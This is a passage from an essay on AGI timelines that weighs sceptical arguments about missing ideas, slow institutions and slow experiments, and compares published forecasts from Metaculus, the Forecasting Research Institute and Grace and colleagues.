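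He also objected to the intuition that AGI could come at any time because no particular obstacle stands in the way. A bridge does not hold weight merely because nothing prevents it; engineers have to know how to build one. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that things which grow often do succeed unless something blocks them, as when farmers bred better animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Benson-Tilsen thought the comparison failed because breeders start with animals that evolution has already made capable, while AI developers start with almost nothing. The comparison now favours Kokotajlo more than it did then, because developers start from pretrained models that can already do a great deal, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever works.

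The mathematical results of 2026 are also hard for the essay's argument to explain. Benson-Tilsen wrote that a language model's concepts come mostly from its data and, unlike a person's, do not change to fit new contexts. A model with these limits should have had great difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis, even with Alpöge's guidance. He could reply, as Mowshowitz did about Go, that the feat needed less general intelligence than we thought, but someone who says this after every feat will never learn that the missing ideas have arrived.

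The premise most likely to fail is that original thinkers are scarce. If AI itself could find the ideas, discovery would no longer depend on a few people. In the example with three ideas, a fivefold speed-up would cut the median wait from 27 years to a little over five. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has not happened yet. Someone who believes that ideas are missing can therefore still hold the premise, but would have to give up much of the long timeline if METR's next assessment came out differently.

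Few people are sure whether any ideas are missing, and this uncertainty alone can make a long wait quite likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods are enough. If they are, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and if they are not, the yearly chance is 1%. The chance for the first year is about 10%, as in the earlier example. But each year without AGI makes it more likely that something is missing, so the forecaster's yearly chance falls to 7% after 2030 and to 3% after ten years, even though AI progress has not slowed. The median arrival year is 2037, and the chance that AGI takes more than twenty years is 41%, compared with 12% for someone who keeps the yearly chance at 10%.

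It is therefore much easier to defend a substantial chance that decades remain than the claim that they do. Serious doubt about whether current methods are enough can justify a 41% chance, but the claim requires confidence that they are not.

Benson-Tilsen did not find a long wait for AGI reassuring. He thought that nobody had a good idea for making AGI safe, and that people who expected it within ten years were neglecting projects that would take 20 or 50 years to produce results.

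### Slow institutions and slow experiments

Other sceptics expect the world outside the AI companies to determine the pace. They reject the view, described by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible scepticism. Its adherents accept that AI is advancing rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever people do, but they doubt the predicted speed and scale. He counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among them.

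Slow institutions can delay the effects of AGI without delaying AGI. Electricity took decades to change how people lived after engineers learned to generate it. A hospital might likewise refuse to let an AI make decisions until regulators approve it, insurers cover it and doctors trust it. If AI could do nearly all cognitive work in 2032 but most employers didn't use it until 2050, AGI would still have arrived in 2032 by any definition based on ability. So a forecaster could expect AGI in 2032 and still expect national output to grow at its usual rate until 2050.

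The outside world can delay AGI itself only if it supplies something that AI needs in order to improve. People learn a great deal by doing their jobs, and much innovation comes from firms that try something, see it fail and change it. An AI that works only on computers may lack this experience until businesses let it do the work. Suppose an AI that designs drugs can improve its judgment only by seeing the results of clinical trials, and each trial takes five years. Four rounds of learning then take twenty years, however many chips its developer owns. Its scores on software tasks could keep rising steadily the whole time.

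How widely this argument applies depends on how much cognitive work resembles drug development. AI research bears little resemblance to it, because it takes place almost entirely on computers, most experiments take days or weeks, and the companies that build AI can use it in their own research without persuading a customer or a regulator. AI could therefore become very good at AI research while most of the economy still looked normal. A company can also pool the experience of many copies of an AI. This would not make a patient respond to a drug any sooner, but a million copies that each worked in an office for a year would gather a million years of experience, which might make up for learning less from each case.

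Williams also argues that changes as large and fast as those predicted for the next few years are extremely rare in history, so we should ask for very strong evidence before expecting one. This skepticism has a mixed record in past forecasts. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as Williams recalls, and AI won it that July. Skepticism has worked much better for forecasting employment and national output, but forecasts of AGI depend mainly on what AI can do.

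Williams concedes that he knows of no decisive argument for the sceptical side, and that sceptics must allow that their opponents may be right. He also thinks that the best sceptical arguments, even if they succeed, don't change the predicted direction of events. They imply that automated research will speed up progress less than its proponents expect and that the consequences will be more gradual.

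### What current forecasts count as AGI

Published forecasts range from a good chance of AGI before 2028 to a median date in the next century, and they are about quite different events.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
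| Metaculus | July 2026 | Someone announces the first "general AI system" | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
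| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |

Differences in definition explain less of the spread than one might think. The AI that Lifland and colleagues describe has to beat the top experts. The expert panel, LEAP, asked about a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is an easier test, yet the panel's dates are about two decades later.

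The panel's definition is harder to meet in other respects. The system has to be on sale, so an AI that a company kept for its own research would not count. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. The date is the year in which more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could be well after it is built if experts argue about it as they have about earlier models. These conditions might add several years, but hardly twenty.

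The year 2050 is also earlier than the panel's true median. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's dates assume that this happens, and give a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, perhaps around 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

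The experts expected AGI late but still thought AI could have large effects by 2040. On average, they gave a 24% chance that AI would by then rank in importance with technologies such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. The combined 35% is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

Forecasters on Metaculus have hardly changed their estimates lately. In February 2025, their median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, with half of the probability between October 2026 and April 2038. By July 2026, the median had moved seven months later, even though AI had beaten most forecasts of its test scores since then. Part of the reason may be that the question requires a system that can also control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car, and AI has progressed more slowly in robotics than in mathematics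 and programming. The July median for "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone, was September 2027.

Surveys of researchers have been less stable. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and Grace and colleagues report that the date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. A median that can move 48 years in a single year is weak evidence that decades remain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that even people who know AI systems well have no verifiable record of predicting AGI.

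LEAP's experts answered in the spring, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Some of them probably expect AGI sooner now, but their answers to another question suggest the change might be small. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Both groups still put AGI about twenty years after that milestone.

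METR's result for GPT-6 Astra implies an 80% time horizon of about ten hours, so AI may already have passed the milestone. If the experts learned this and kept the same twenty-year gap between the milestone and AGI, their date for AGI would move only from 2050 to about 2046. People who reason this way don't think the time horizon is what holds AGI back, so they wouldn't expect a limit on its growth over the next few years to delay AGI. Only evidence about the abilities and conditions they think must follow the milestone would bring their date much closer.
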